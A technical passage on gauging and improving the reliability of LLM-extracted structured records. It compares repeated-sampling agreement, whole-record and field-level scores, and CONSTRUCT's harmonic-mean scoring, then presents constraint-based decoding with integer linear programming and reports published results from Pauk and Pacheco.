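Repeated sampling preserves the links between fields if the program compares complete records. Suppose ten runs on the Harlow invoice give Canada with CAD six times and United States with USD four times. Each field on its own has an agreement of 0.6, and multiplying the two would give 0.36 for the pair, whereas counting the pairs directly gives 0.6. The reviewer can also see from the pairs that confirming the country would determine the currency.

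Comparing complete records across runs becomes impractical when the records are long. If each of 56 fields independently took its usual value in 98% of runs, only 32% of runs would produce the usual record in full, and five runs would give a very poor estimate of that share. The comparison also doesn't help with errors that recur, as when a stain across two fields produces the same two wrong values in every run.

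A single score for the whole record avoids the need to combine field scores. A team can compare it directly with the share of records that are entirely right, without assuming anything about dependence. But each checked record provides only one label, and the score doesn't show which fields are wrong. Goh and Mueller also found that a verifier scoring a whole record systematically overlooked mistakes in some fields, which it caught when it had to score every field.

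CONSTRUCT's mix of record and field scores is meant to catch such oversights. Goh and Mueller describe its harmonic mean of the field scores as a soft minimum, but it isn't an estimate of the joint probability. If the field scores are read as probabilities, the smallest one is an upper limit on the joint probability, and the harmonic mean is never below it. Ten fields at 0.95 have a harmonic mean of 0.95, the upper limit derived earlier. So do 56 fields at 0.95, although their joint probability would be about 0.06 if their errors were independent.

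The harmonic mean also becomes less sensitive to a single low score as records get longer. If one field scores 0.10 and the rest score 0.95, the harmonic mean is 0.43 for a record with seven fields but 0.82 for one with 56. A threshold tuned on short records could therefore let through a long record with an obvious error.

In one of the published examples, CONSTRUCT scored three fields at 0.95 and a fourth at 0.25, and gave the whole record 0.64. The field scored at 0.25 is wrong because GPT-4.1 mini invented an insured object. If these scores were probabilities, the record could have at most a 0.25 chance of being right, since a record is right only if every field is. Goh and Mueller aim to detect errors and don't claim that the scores are calibrated.

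### Enforcing consistency between fields

A program can also use known relations between fields to choose their values. In *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, Pauk and Pacheco (EACL 2026) have a model score the possible values of each part in separate prompts. They then use integer linear programming, a method for optimising yes-or-no choices under constraints, to pick the combination with the highest total score among those that break no rule.

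For the Harlow invoice, separate prompts might give Canada 0.6 and the United States 0.4, and give USD 0.9 and CAD 0.1. Choosing each field alone would pair Canada with USD. If a rule requires each country to use its own currency, the program adds the scores in each allowed pair and gets 0.7 for Canada with CAD and 1.3 for the United States with USD. It picks the second pair, which corrects the country.

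Pauk and Pacheco used two tasks. The first was to identify the moral concern in a politician's tweet and the role of each person or thing it mentions, where the roles had to fit the concern. The second was to decide which mentions in a text refer to the same thing, where if A matches B and B matches C, A has to match C. The table gives macro F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For the tweets, the table covers only the moral concern.

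| Task and score | F1 without rules | F1 with rules | Violations without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.447 | 0.512 | 1,367 |
| Tweets, GPT-5, repeated samples | 0.563 | 0.567 | 817 |
| Biomedical mentions, Mistral 7B, true/false | 0.799 | 0.823 | 29,808 |
| Biomedical mentions, Mistral 7B, written confidence | 0.599 | 0.577 | 123,272 |

The rules removed every violation and usually improved accuracy. They added only about 0.1 seconds per tweet and 3 seconds per biomedical document. The gain in accuracy was tiny for GPT-5, and accuracy fell on biomedical mentions with written confidences. Pauk and Pacheco suspect that those original scores were too poor for the rules to help. Making mostly bad guesses consistent can spread an error instead of removing it.

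Scoring the parts separately can also lower performance. GPT-5 scored 0.577 on the moral concern and 0.535 on the roles when it wrote the whole structure at once with the rules in its prompt, compared with 0.567 and 0.473 when the parts were sampled separately and the rules were enforced. The prompts differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that conditioning one part on another can help as well as harm.

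The rules may be wrong for some documents. A Canadian firm can bill in US dollars, and a strict rule would turn that correct record into an incorrect one. Rules also can't catch errors that are consistent with each other, such as Canada with CAD. If the program took its scores from the original record, where CAD had 0.98 because the model had already written "Canada", that pair would have the highest total, 1.58, and the program would keep both wrong values.
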